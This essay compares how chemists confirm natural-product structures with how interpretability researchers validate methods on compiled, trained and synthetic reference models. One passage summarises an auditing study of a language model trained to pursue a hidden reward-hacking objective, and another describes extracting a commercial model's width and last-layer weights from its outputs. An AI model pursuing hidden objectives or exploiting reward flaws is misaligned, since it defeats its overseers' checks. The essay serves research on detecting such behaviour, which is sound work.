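In total synthesis, chemists build the proposed structure from simple starting materials, using reactions with well-understood outcomes, and compare the product's spectra with those of the natural compound. *Enhancing Efficiency of Natural Product Structure Revision* (Elyashberg, Tyagarajan and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strongest evidence for a structure. If the spectra differ, the proposed structure is wrong, unless one of the reactions did something unexpected, but the chemists still don't know the right one.

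The structure of samoquasine A, a compound from the seeds of the sugar apple, took 18 years to confirm. The group that isolated it proposed a structure in 2000. Two years later they withdrew it and said the compound was identical to another called perlolidine, without explaining how they knew. Other chemists made the original structure in 2003, found that it did not match the natural compound, and proposed a third. That structure was synthesized in 2007 and did not match either. In 2008, two chemists calculated the carbon shifts of 48 isomers and concluded that samoquasine A was perlolidine. A synthesis of perlolidine confirmed this in 2018.

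Chemists also have to compare the spectra carefully. A synthesis disproved the first structure proposed for synargentolide A, a compound from a South African mint. Another group then made a different isomer and judged by eye that its proton spectrum matched the natural compound's. A later analysis extracted the exact shifts and coupling constants and found small differences, which showed that the second structure was wrong too.

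### Hexacyclinol

The chemist Udo Gräfe found hexacyclinol in a fungus from dead wood in Siberia, and in 2002 he proposed a structure for it that contained an endoperoxide, a bridge of two linked oxygen atoms. In February 2006, James La Clair reported a total synthesis of this structure, which seemed to confirm it. Later, Scott Rychnovsky of the University of California, Irvine, was struck by how strained the bridge was, and calculated the carbon spectrum that a molecule with this structure should have (Halford, 2006, *Hexacyclinol Debate Heats Up*).

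The results are in the supporting data to Rychnovsky (2006), *Predicting NMR Spectra by Computational Methods*. He ran the same calculation on three other natural products to see how large the errors normally are:

| Structure | Average error (ppm) | Largest error (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Elisapterosin B | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Maoecrystal V | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Elisabethin A | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Hexacyclinol, published structure | 6.8 | 22.0 |
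| Hexacyclinol, revised structure | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| The same, with two peaks exchanged | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| The same, in a different conformer | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The published structure was clearly wrong. Rychnovsky based his alternative on panepophenanthrin, a compound from another strain of the same fungus. His structure has two epoxides, which are three-membered rings containing an oxygen atom, in place of the peroxide bridge.

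At first the alternative did not fit well either. Two carbons were off by 17.2 and 18.5 ppm in opposite directions, which suggested that Gräfe's group had assigned their peaks the wrong way round. Rychnovsky exchanged the peaks and also tried a second conformer, which fitted better, although its calculated energy was higher. The exchange does not explain why the alternative fits so much better, because it would lower the published structure's average error only from 6.8 to about 6.5 ppm. This matters because a sceptic could have objected that he was adjusting the analysis until it gave the answer he wanted.

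Within months, John Porco's group at Boston University confirmed the revised structure by synthesising it. According to Halford, the synthetic compound's proton spectrum was identical to that of Gräfe's compound, and a crystal of it had the framework Rychnovsky had proposed. The work was not fully independent of Rychnovsky, since he and Bardhan were among Porco's co-authors (2006). However, *(+)-Hexacyclinol*, by Pinkerton, Banwell and Willis, also reports a crystal structure with two epoxide rings, from a separate synthesis.

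La Clair's synthesis is harder to explain. Two later reviews, *Are we still chasing molecules that were never there?* (2024) and Al-Hamoud's *False Novelty in Antibacterial Natural-Product Discovery* (2026), say that the spectra of his product did not match, which would make this an ordinary case of synthesis exposing an error. But Halford's report from the time says that La Clair's proton spectrum was very similar to Porco's, although the two molecules were supposed to have different skeletons. La Clair replied that the hydrogens in both have similar surroundings. Later calculations make that explanation unlikely, because they predict many differences between the two spectra.

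In 2012, the journal and La Clair agreed to retract the paper. According to the notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Chemistry journal and author retract paper dogged by questions since its publication* (2012), nobody could validate the synthesis because the paper lacked experimental procedures, data on the intermediate compounds and copies of important spectra. For six years, the literature contained a total synthesis that appeared to confirm a wrong structure. An independent check is only useful if other people can examine it. *The value of universally available raw NMR data* argues for publishing the instrument's original data, and notes that chemists still report natural products with chemically impossible formulas.

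### Counting the errors

The available figures count only errors that have been found, so they do not show what share of published structures is wrong. The largest is about 1,000 articles with incorrect structures between 1990 and 2004, which *ACD/Structure Elucidator*, a history of a commercial program for structure determination, attributes to a 2005 review by Nicolaou and Snyder. This figure is second-hand and comes from people who sell software. A firmer count comes from *Pitfalls in the structural elucidation of small molecules* (2022), which found 215 wrong structures of marine natural products reported between July 2010 and August 2021, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Reveal Major Pitfalls Plaguing Structural Elucidation of Marine Natural Products* (2022).

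The closest figure to an error rate comes from research with a different aim. Chhetri and colleagues describe a group that collected 119 molecules with measured carbon shifts to improve calculations for carbons bonded to sulfur, chlorine, bromine or iodine. The structures of 16 of these molecules (13%) later had to be revised. The shifts of such carbons are unusually hard to calculate, so the figure probably does not apply to natural products in general. A better estimate may come from the Natural Products Atlas, which lists 36,545 compounds from microbes. Poynton reports in *The Natural Products Atlas 3.0* that the database has begun to record revisions on a large scale.

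All of these counts are probably too low. Chemists mostly discover errors by synthesising the proposed structure, as Yan, Garzan and colleagues note in *A Minimalist NMR Approach for the Structural Revision of Mucoxin*, and they only synthesise compounds that interest them. Errors in the structures of other compounds can stay in the literature indefinitely.

### Where the mistakes come from

Two causes each account for 23% of the errors in the marine survey. One is misreading the nuclear Overhauser effect (NOE), an NMR signal that shows which hydrogens are close together in space and so helps chemists work out how groups are arranged. In the first proposed structure of cordycepol A, a compound from a parasitic fungus, two hydrogens that supposedly gave such a signal would have been at least 6.4 ångströms apart, too far to produce one. Several hydrogens absorb in the same narrow range, so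 the chemists may have assigned the signal to the wrong one.

The other leading cause is faulty comparison of NMR spectra. Elyashberg and colleagues describe two similar compounds from the maca root, macahydantoins A and B. A synthesis had confirmed the structure of A, so the chemists who isolated the compounds concluded that the similar structure they had proposed for B was also right. It was wrong, although findings from one sample usually transfer to another in this field.

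Mistakes in chemical derivatisation, converting the unknown into a related compound that is easier to study, account for another 10%, and mass spectrometry for 7%. In one mass spectrometry error, chemists reported one bromine atom in a family of red algae compounds that actually had two bromines and a chlorine. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that the peak from intact molecules was too weak to see. Some errors were unavoidable. For meridane, every two-dimensional NMR peak linking a hydrogen to a nearby carbon fitted both the wrong structure and the right one.

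Most errors concern how groups are arranged in space rather than which atoms are bonded. Al-Hamoud cites an earlier set of 21 revised structures, 13 of which had only this kind of error. In six of eight recent cases involving antibacterial compounds, the error or gap was purely spatial. Chemists would expect this pattern, because spatial arrangement is the part of a structure that spectra constrain least.

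### Revisions from calculated spectra, 2018 to 2025

Chemists now commonly use calculation to find errors without making the compound. *Brief overview of recently reported misassigned natural products* (Beduru and Kutateladze, 2026) reviews revisions from 2018 to 2025 that used DU8ML, a method that combines quantum calculations with machine learning to predict chemical shifts and coupling constants. *Reaction Products Revised and Mechanisms Revisited with Machine Learning-Augmented Computational NMR* (Beduru et al., 2026) also applies the method to the products of published laboratory reactions.

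Al-Hamoud compares the recent revisions with the earlier set of 21 and argues that errors would have become rarer if poor instruments had caused them. The review attributes the errors to how chemists interpret their data. That may be right, but Beduru and Kutateladze describe their collection as a personal selection, so its size doesn't show how often errors occur. Better detection methods would also reveal more errors even if chemists were making fewer.

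A structure revised by calculation is also inferred from a spectrum, and it can be wrong too. *Are we still chasing molecules that were never there?* discusses isoserrin A, which chemists isolated from a plant in 2020. An earlier version of Kutateladze's method gave the published structure a typical error of 3.93 ppm, when correct structures usually have 1.0 to 1.8. After trying other structures, the group found one with an error of 1.35 ppm. It contains a chlorine atom that does not fit the original mass spectrum, so they had to assume that the first team had misread a peak. As of early 2024, nobody had confirmed the new structure by synthesis or by isolating the compound again. In *Bromination of endo-7-norbornene derivatives revisited*, other chemists returned to published work of theirs that Kutateladze's group had revised, and reported that the computational method had failed.

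Elyashberg and colleagues are more confident in calculation. They took twelve cases in which chemists had used total synthesis to revise a structure, and argue that a structure-generating program could have made the synthesis unnecessary in every case. For macahydantoin B, the program produced 124 candidates in six seconds and ranked the correct one first. But they already knew the correct structures, and the results depended on the program's settings. For dichomitol, a compound from a wood-rotting fungus, the program generated only one structure under its strict assumptions, and that structure was wrong. The correct structure appeared only after they allowed two NMR peaks to come from atoms further apart than usual. A chemist in 2004 would have had little reason to loosen the assumptions after getting a single answer with acceptable average errors.

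### Ground truth as agreement

Of the corrections in the marine survey, 38% came from total synthesis, 9% from X-ray crystallography, 17% from reinterpreting the NMR data, and about another 17% from calculation. So chemists found roughly half the errors by establishing the structure with a separate method, and about a third by re-examining the spectra. Re-examination depends partly on synthesis and crystallography, which supply the confirmed structures that chemists use to judge calculated shifts.

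Any of these methods can be wrong, so chemists call a structure established when methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Porco's group located the atoms in hexacyclinol using a synthetic crystal, which by itself could not show that the fungus makes the same compound. The NMR comparison connected the crystal to the natural compound but did not show where the atoms were. A crystallographer might confuse nitrogen with oxygen, and a synthetic chemist might misjudge a reaction, but neither mistake makes the other more likely. For the antibiotic myxovalargin, chemists combined evidence from the genes of the bacterium that makes it, a total synthesis, and electron microscope images of the compound bound to its target. Together, these showed that two of its building blocks were the mirror images of those in the published structure.

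Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Suppose two methods are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and even then they will not always give the same wrong answer. If half of each method's errors come from an assumption they share, both are wrong in at least 5% of cases, and they may well give the same wrong answer.

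This is a problem for much of the evidence about neural networks. Chemists published hundreds of wrong structures even though they had large libraries and a good theory of chemical shifts. Interpretability researchers have smaller libraries and less theory, and their methods often share assumptions. For example, the susceptibility clusters and the matching sparse-autoencoder features came from models trained on the same text. Interchange interventions are more independent, but they still confirmed two rival algorithms in one XOR network.

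Amey and colleagues' replacement for DEERNet is closer to a total synthesis. However, they compared its performance with the network's, which is like checking that a synthetic compound smells the same as the natural one, whereas Porco's group compared spectra. The corresponding test for a network would be to build a second network known to run the proposed algorithm, take the same internal measurements on both, and see whether the measurements match.

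## AI models built with a known mechanism as substitutes for reference samples

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on part of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation. The researchers worked out from the weights how simpler neurons for lines and edges combine into curve detectors. They then wrote the weights of a second network by hand from this explanation, without training it or copying any weights from InceptionV1. When shown artificial curves with many radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did.

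This is interpretability's closest equivalent to a total synthesis, because the researchers compared internal responses as well as final answers. The match was rough, though, because the hand-written detectors handled colours and textures badly, so the explanation omitted part of what the natural neurons do. Two networks with different wiring could also respond alike to the same curves. The test also requires an explanation detailed enough to write weights from, which researchers rarely have for a language model.

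More often, researchers use purpose-built models to check their methods, much as chemists try out a new calculation on compounds whose structures they already know. The available substitutes differ in how much their makers know about them:

| Substitute | What its makers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiled into weights | Every step, and where in the network it happens | Nothing that matters for the test |
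| Network trained to follow a program | Which component should carry out each step | How its weights do so |
| Synthetic activations | Every feature, and when it is active | Nothing, but there is no network to explain |
| Model with a planted behaviour | What they trained it to do | The mechanism |

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Steps that apply a rule to each position in the text separately become blocks of neurons, and steps that gather information from several positions become attention heads.

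One of their programs reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the compiled model computes the following:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an x? (neurons) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of that row so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model's internal signal has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two each hold one row of results. Anyone who tests an interpretability method on this model knows exactly what the method should find.

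Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each quantity has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into fewer dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training them to fit the same signals into fewer dimensions. The program above worked as well in 6 dimensions as in 14.

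For a program that sorts numbers, the compression changed the mechanism. The original model works out each number's place in the sorted list and records it by switching on the dimension assigned to that place. The compressed model seems to record the place as a single quantity instead. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The researchers noticed the change because they had the original for comparison. Without it, they would have had a realistic model with a wrong description of how it worked, like a chemical reference standard that has decomposed and no longer matches its label.

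Nobody is likely to compile a full language model either, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. They advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Networks trained to follow a known program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the known program but find the weights by training. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer with interchange interventions. Each intervention replaces the result of a program step with its value from another input, and replaces the assigned component's activation with its value from that same input. The training penalises any difference between the program's output and the transformer's.

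An earlier form of this training had a loophole because it never tampered with the components that had no assigned step. Suppose one component of a network should compute 3x + 2, and two spare components contribute x and −x. These contributions cancel, so the network passes every test on the assigned component. But if the input is 4 and a researcher replaces the contribution of x with its value for an input of 1, the output changes from 14 to 11, which shows that the spare components are part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also penalising any change in the output when they swap a spare component's activations. They have trained 86 small models this way, of which 85 follow programs and one follows a simplified version of a published circuit for the task with John and Mary.

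The researchers then checked whether the spare components had become irrelevant. Replacing their activations with those from other inputs, or with averages, had almost no effect on the output, but replacing them with zeros changed it. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the intended circuits are not entirely accurate, though they point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

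The training and most of the checks rely on the same kind of intervention, so an error in it could go unnoticed in both. The mislabelled standard for TIC10 shows how much trouble a wrong reference can cause.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare methods that search for circuits. One method, ACDC, intervenes on connections and discards those that make little difference. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which components to keep. ACDC was clearly better on these models, with a randomly chosen ACDC result beating a randomly chosen one from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks, the two had performed about equally well, but that comparison relied mostly on circuits that people had identified by hand.

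A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, which describe how the output responds to a very small change in a signal. EAP did poorly on these models, where gradients were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained the models to perfect accuracy. The low scores of EAP and subnetwork probing may therefore be partly due to how the test models were made. A refined version, EAP-IG, which combines gradients from several points, did about as well as ACDC.

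### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A researcher who has found several circuits usually chooses among them by their faithfulness scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. Their main score compares the full model's probabilities p for the possible outputs with the circuit's probabilities q:

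D = Σ p ln(p/q)

A smaller average D indicates a more faithful circuit. To run a circuit alone, the researchers replace every signal that reaches it from outside with activations from other prompts, averages or zeros. They then measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, and call a pair of circuits misranked if the one that matches the full model less often has the better score.

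The experiments used four search methods, each run 30 times, on four tasks in pretrained language models and on ten InterpBench models. The table compares circuits found by the same method, with replacement signals taken from other prompts. The loss is how much less often the preferred circuit agrees with the full model than the other circuit does, averaged over the misranked pairs.

| Search method | Language models: pairs misranked | Loss (points) | InterpBench: pairs misranked | Loss (points) |
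|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The losses for language models are small, although the misranking rates look alarming. Each circuit faced 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so one point corresponds to about three runs in 300. Some reversals are also inevitable because the two measures assess different things. Suppose the full model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 chooses the same answer as the model, but its D is 1.18. A second circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 chooses the other answer, but one could reasonably call it more faithful because its D is only 0.02.

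Larger reversals are harder to explain away, and the clearest come from models with a known circuit. Geng and colleagues took the known circuit of each InterpBench model and swapped some of its connections for others. In one model, when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, an altered circuit scored better than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. The known circuit agreed with the full model 99.89% of the time, while the altered circuits that beat it agreed 61 percentage points less often on average. A researcher relying on the score without knowing the mechanism would have had good reason to report a badly damaged circuit.

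Geng and colleagues attribute such failures to the changed context in which a circuit runs. As an invented example, suppose a neuron receives a signal a from inside the circuit and a steady signal of 5 from outside, and computes max(0, a + 5 − 5). In the full network, it passes on a whenever a is positive. If a researcher replaces the outside signal with zero, the neuron computes max(0, a − 5), which is zero whenever a is below 5. The circuit then appears broken even though it contains the right neuron, and a worse circuit that doesn't depend on the outside signal can score higher.

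To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misrankings that also appeared on new prompts. They restored some of the full model's original signals without changing either circuit, trying up to 50 sets of signals per case. In 96 cases, they found a set that made the score favour the better circuit, including on prompts they had not used in the search. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

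The experiment is good evidence that context contributes to misranking. It doesn't show how much, because with 50 attempts some close pairs could change order by luck. Knowing how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking would help. The researchers also measured which circuit was better with signals from other prompts in place, so that comparison has an altered context too. Chemists can keep the solvent the same, but a faithfulness test removes the rest of the network, which is a circuit's natural context.

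### Synthetic activations with known features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different kind of standard, with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They made activations by adding about 20 features at a time in varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct numbers of dictionary entries and active features.

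The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's mean squared error to the variance of the activations. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the features.

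In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features because different sets of features can add up to the same activation. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 3) could come from one diagonal feature or from two features that lie along the axes. With thousands of directions in 100 dimensions, there are many more ways to approximate an activation. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

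Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, whose true features nobody knows, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which some of the weights were fixed at random values or kept close to a random start. Like decoy spectra, these versions are ones a useful test should reject. The table gives results for BatchTopK on two tests besides reconstruction. One measures how well a single dictionary entry identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing would score 0.50. The other checks whether changing entries can edit one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language its people speak.

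| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Writing directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels did not distinguish the restricted SAEs from the fully trained one either. A language model that saw only an entry's label predicted which texts would activate the entry with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start. Each writing direction in that restricted SAE had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The researchers calculate that, if a given feature could point in any direction, the chance of any of the SAE's 73,728 writing directions being able to reach it is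 less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

The decoys that Scheubert and colleagues made from random peaks were too easy to reject, while partly random SAEs are surprisingly hard to reject. Korznikov and colleagues still found that full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better identification of concepts in 21 of 30, and better editing in 20 of 30. They present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. A high score on one of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing what a partly random SAE would have scored.

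### Checking the benchmarks against known features

The features in that experiment were independent of one another, but those in a real network probably are not. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger standard with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form trees, so "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" excludes "bird". Other features tend to occur together, and a few are common while most are rare. For each sample, a program selects the active features, assigns each a strength, and adds up their directions.

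They trained SAEs with only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features. They scored how well each entry's activity matched that of its nearest true feature using F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

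The synthetic data also reproduced some patterns that researchers had seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, had the best features but reconstructed activations relatively poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their entries one at a time, reconstructed activations well but had worse features. When the researchers made the features overlap more, the matching-pursuit SAEs became better at reconstruction but worse at finding features. These parallels are some evidence that the synthetic activations resemble real ones in important ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include in the synthetic data.

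Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks that rank SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE directly from the known features.

Sparse probing, which tests whether a few entries can identify a concept, tracked true quality fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that involved features the SAEs had room to learn. The other two benchmarks remove the entries most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether the damage is confined to the intended concept, had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 entries. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether a biased classifier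 becomes less biased, had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 entries but −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin also followed four SAEs during training on Gemma-2-2B, and with 500 entries both removal benchmarks gave lower scores as training went on. This points to the same fault in a real model, which suggests that the last result is not peculiar to the synthetic data.

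Sparse probing was also limited, because with 16 entries and single-feature concepts it scored nearly every trained SAE above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps explain how sparse probing can rank trained SAEs sensibly and still give high scores to the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues made. The test could not assess automatic labelling, which requires real text that the synthetic features don't have, so the labels in public feature catalogues remain uncalibrated.

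### Models with a planted behaviour

Full-sized language models can serve as standards only in a weaker sense. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and ask others to find it. They know how they trained the model but not what mechanism the training produced, like a chemist who knows the starting materials of a reaction but has not analysed the product.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about the known flaws of reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it.

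Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams could also read the training data, which held strong clues, so the result does not show how well interpretability would have worked alone. The teams had to describe the model's objective, but not which components produced the behavior or how. Nobody could have checked an answer about the mechanism, because the researchers who planted the objective did not know it either.

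Even with much simpler training, knowing the rules of a task does not establish which circuit a model has learned. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, using fixed rules that the researchers had written. Two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

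### Whether the substitute is close enough

A chemist's reference standard for ethyl acetate is a sample of ethyl acetate itself, but none of the models in this section is the same as the network a researcher wants to explain. The weights of compiled models are mostly zeros, each InterpBench model performs a single small task, and synthetic activations consist of straight directions because their designers chose to build them that way.

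Some of the results suggest that such differences matter. TopK was by far the best SAE on the 3,200 invented features, but on real activations its partly random versions did almost as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified setting. Misranking was also rarer in InterpBench than in language models for three of the four search methods. For EAP-IG, the rates were 2.5% in InterpBench and 24.4% in language models. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but anyone relying on InterpBench alone would have been too confident in the score.

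Chemists also check their methods on compounds other than the unknown, as Rychnovsky did for hexacyclinol. Chemical shifts depend mostly on nearby atoms, so a method's errors on one molecule are a reasonable guide to its errors on another. Without a similar principle for networks, a method's error rate on a small built model may be a poor guide to its error rate on a large trained one.

A method's failure on a built model shows that it will fail on advanced language models only if the built model is easier in every respect that matters to the method. The usual reply to doubts about these tests is that they can refute a method even if they cannot certify it. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails to find accurate circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. But a method can fail because of an oddity in the test model, such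 as its tiny gradients. Geng and colleagues report that circuits found by EAP agreed with the full model only 25.8% of the time on average in one InterpBench model, but 90.5% of the time on the task with two names in a pretrained language model.

The reply is much stronger against general claims about what a score means. A single clear counterexample defeats the argument that an SAE must have found the true features because it reconstructs activations well, and the 3,200 invented features provide one. A benchmark that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones is faulty regardless of where the features came from. Researchers could not have obtained these useful results from a language model whose features nobody knows.

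Better substitutes are possible. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that contain many known circuits at once, which would bring them closer to a language model. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing one component of a trained model with a compiled version of what researchers think it does. If the rest of the model then produced the same internal signals and answers as before, that would support the explanation in the network it was meant to explain. But this test, like the hand-written curve detectors, requires an explanation precise enough to write as a program.

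## Hidden structure and missing description

Explaining a network as a program is hard partly because researchers don't agree on what form the explanation should take, even when they have the network's weights and can see everything in it. Chemists can't see a molecule, but they know the answer will be a set of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. We can judge how much this difference matters by imagining a chemist who can see everything in the molecule and a researcher who can't see inside the network at all.

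### A chemist with every coordinate

Suppose someone gives a chemist the position of every atom in the unknown with the formula C4H8O2. The molecule has 14 atoms, so this is a list of 42 coordinates. Bonded atoms are much closer together than other atoms, so a short program could turn the list into a drawing of ethyl acetate. The chemist would have no structure left to determine, but might still wonder how the compound reacts or smells.

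Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of this list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces in the universe and can move each atom at will. It points out that knowing all the parts has not brought an understanding of the whole.

Unlike chemists, who have an accepted rule for getting from coordinates to a structure, AI researchers have no accepted rule for getting from a network's weights to a mechanism. This problem occurs even in small networks, though the size of modern ones makes it worse. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied has only 18 connections between neurons, yet tens of thousands of interpretations fitted it.

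### A researcher with only the outputs

Companies often keep the weights of their language models secret, so outsiders can only send prompts and read the outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outputs can still reveal a model's width, which is how many numbers it passes to its last layer. That layer turns them into a much larger set of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. One version of LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

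An invented model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens illustrates this. Its last layer receives two numbers, s and t, and gives the tokens the scores s, t, s + t and s − t. One prompt produces the scores (2, 1, 3, 1) and another produces (1, 3, 4, −2). A third produces (3, 4, 7, −1), which is the sum of the first two. Every other output is also a weighted sum of the first two, so only two outputs are independent, and the width is two.

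Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models. For five of them, it came within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its commercial models, and the company confirmed all five widths. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive.

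This is a good example of the chemist's kind of inference, with indirect measurements, tests on known samples and independent confirmation. It worked because the researchers knew that the answer had to be a whole number and knew the general design of the last layer, which was public. The same approach works on other hidden systems. In *ProcReverser* (2026), AI agents infer properties of commercial processors from outside measurements, although some properties may remain undetermined.

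Researchers can learn about as much about a model's mechanisms from its width as chemists can learn about a compound's bonds from its molecular weight. Carlini and colleagues could also recover the weights of the last layer, up to a transformation they could not determine from the outputs, but they saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it. So researchers need to look inside a network, but they also need to know what would count as an answer.

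### What would count as an answer

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many assume that features and circuits make up algorithms that people can understand. But even the word "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a node in a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes these different uses to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

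"Mechanism" is just as broad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for any organisation of activations, features or transformations that produces a behaviour. Early definitions of "mechanistic interpretability" were narrower and compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many researchers came to use the term for any inspection of a model's internals.

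This makes it harder to combine evidence. Of three researchers studying how GPT-2 small handles the sentence about John and Mary, one might report a list of attention heads, another a set of directions, and the third a short program. All three could be right, or all three wrong, and it wouldn't be obvious whether their reports agreed or conflicted. When chemists use NMR and crystallography on one compound, both methods lead to a description of how its atoms are arranged and bonded, so a disagreement shows that something is wrong.

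Baker and colleagues define structure as whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses, so they don't have to choose its form in advance. This definition works equally well for magnets, molecules and networks, but it doesn't specify what the cause looks like. In practice, they look for the main patterns in a table of susceptibilities, so the result depends on which texts and components they include. A chemist's table of peaks also depends on the instrument, but chemists use it as evidence for a structure they can describe without mentioning the instrument.

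Ayonrinde and Jaburi want something closer to the chemist's structure, an algorithm that is faithful to the network. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. A Clock explanation of a Pizza network would fail this test even if it gave the right sums. However, the definition is useful only if people can understand the network's algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that interpretability is intractable without it.

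An explanation of a network has to be simpler than the network as well as faithful to it, because the network is already a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Interchange interventions test whether a simpler model is faithful to the network, using a formal definition called causal abstraction. Sun and Toneva object that an explanation either meets this definition or does not, although explanations can be more or less complete.

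Another approach is to judge explanations by their virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these from several schools in the philosophy of science. One of them is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability of the observed data under the explanation. Adding a special case for every result that doesn't fit improves accuracy, but the added complexity should outweigh the improvement.

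Complexity has no agreed measure. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 1,024 features and uses 30 of them to describe an activation, while another has 1,048,576 features and uses 20. The second description is simpler if we count features. But naming a feature takes 10 bits in the first dictionary and 20 bits in the second, so the first description is simpler if we count the bits needed to name its features (300 versus 400).

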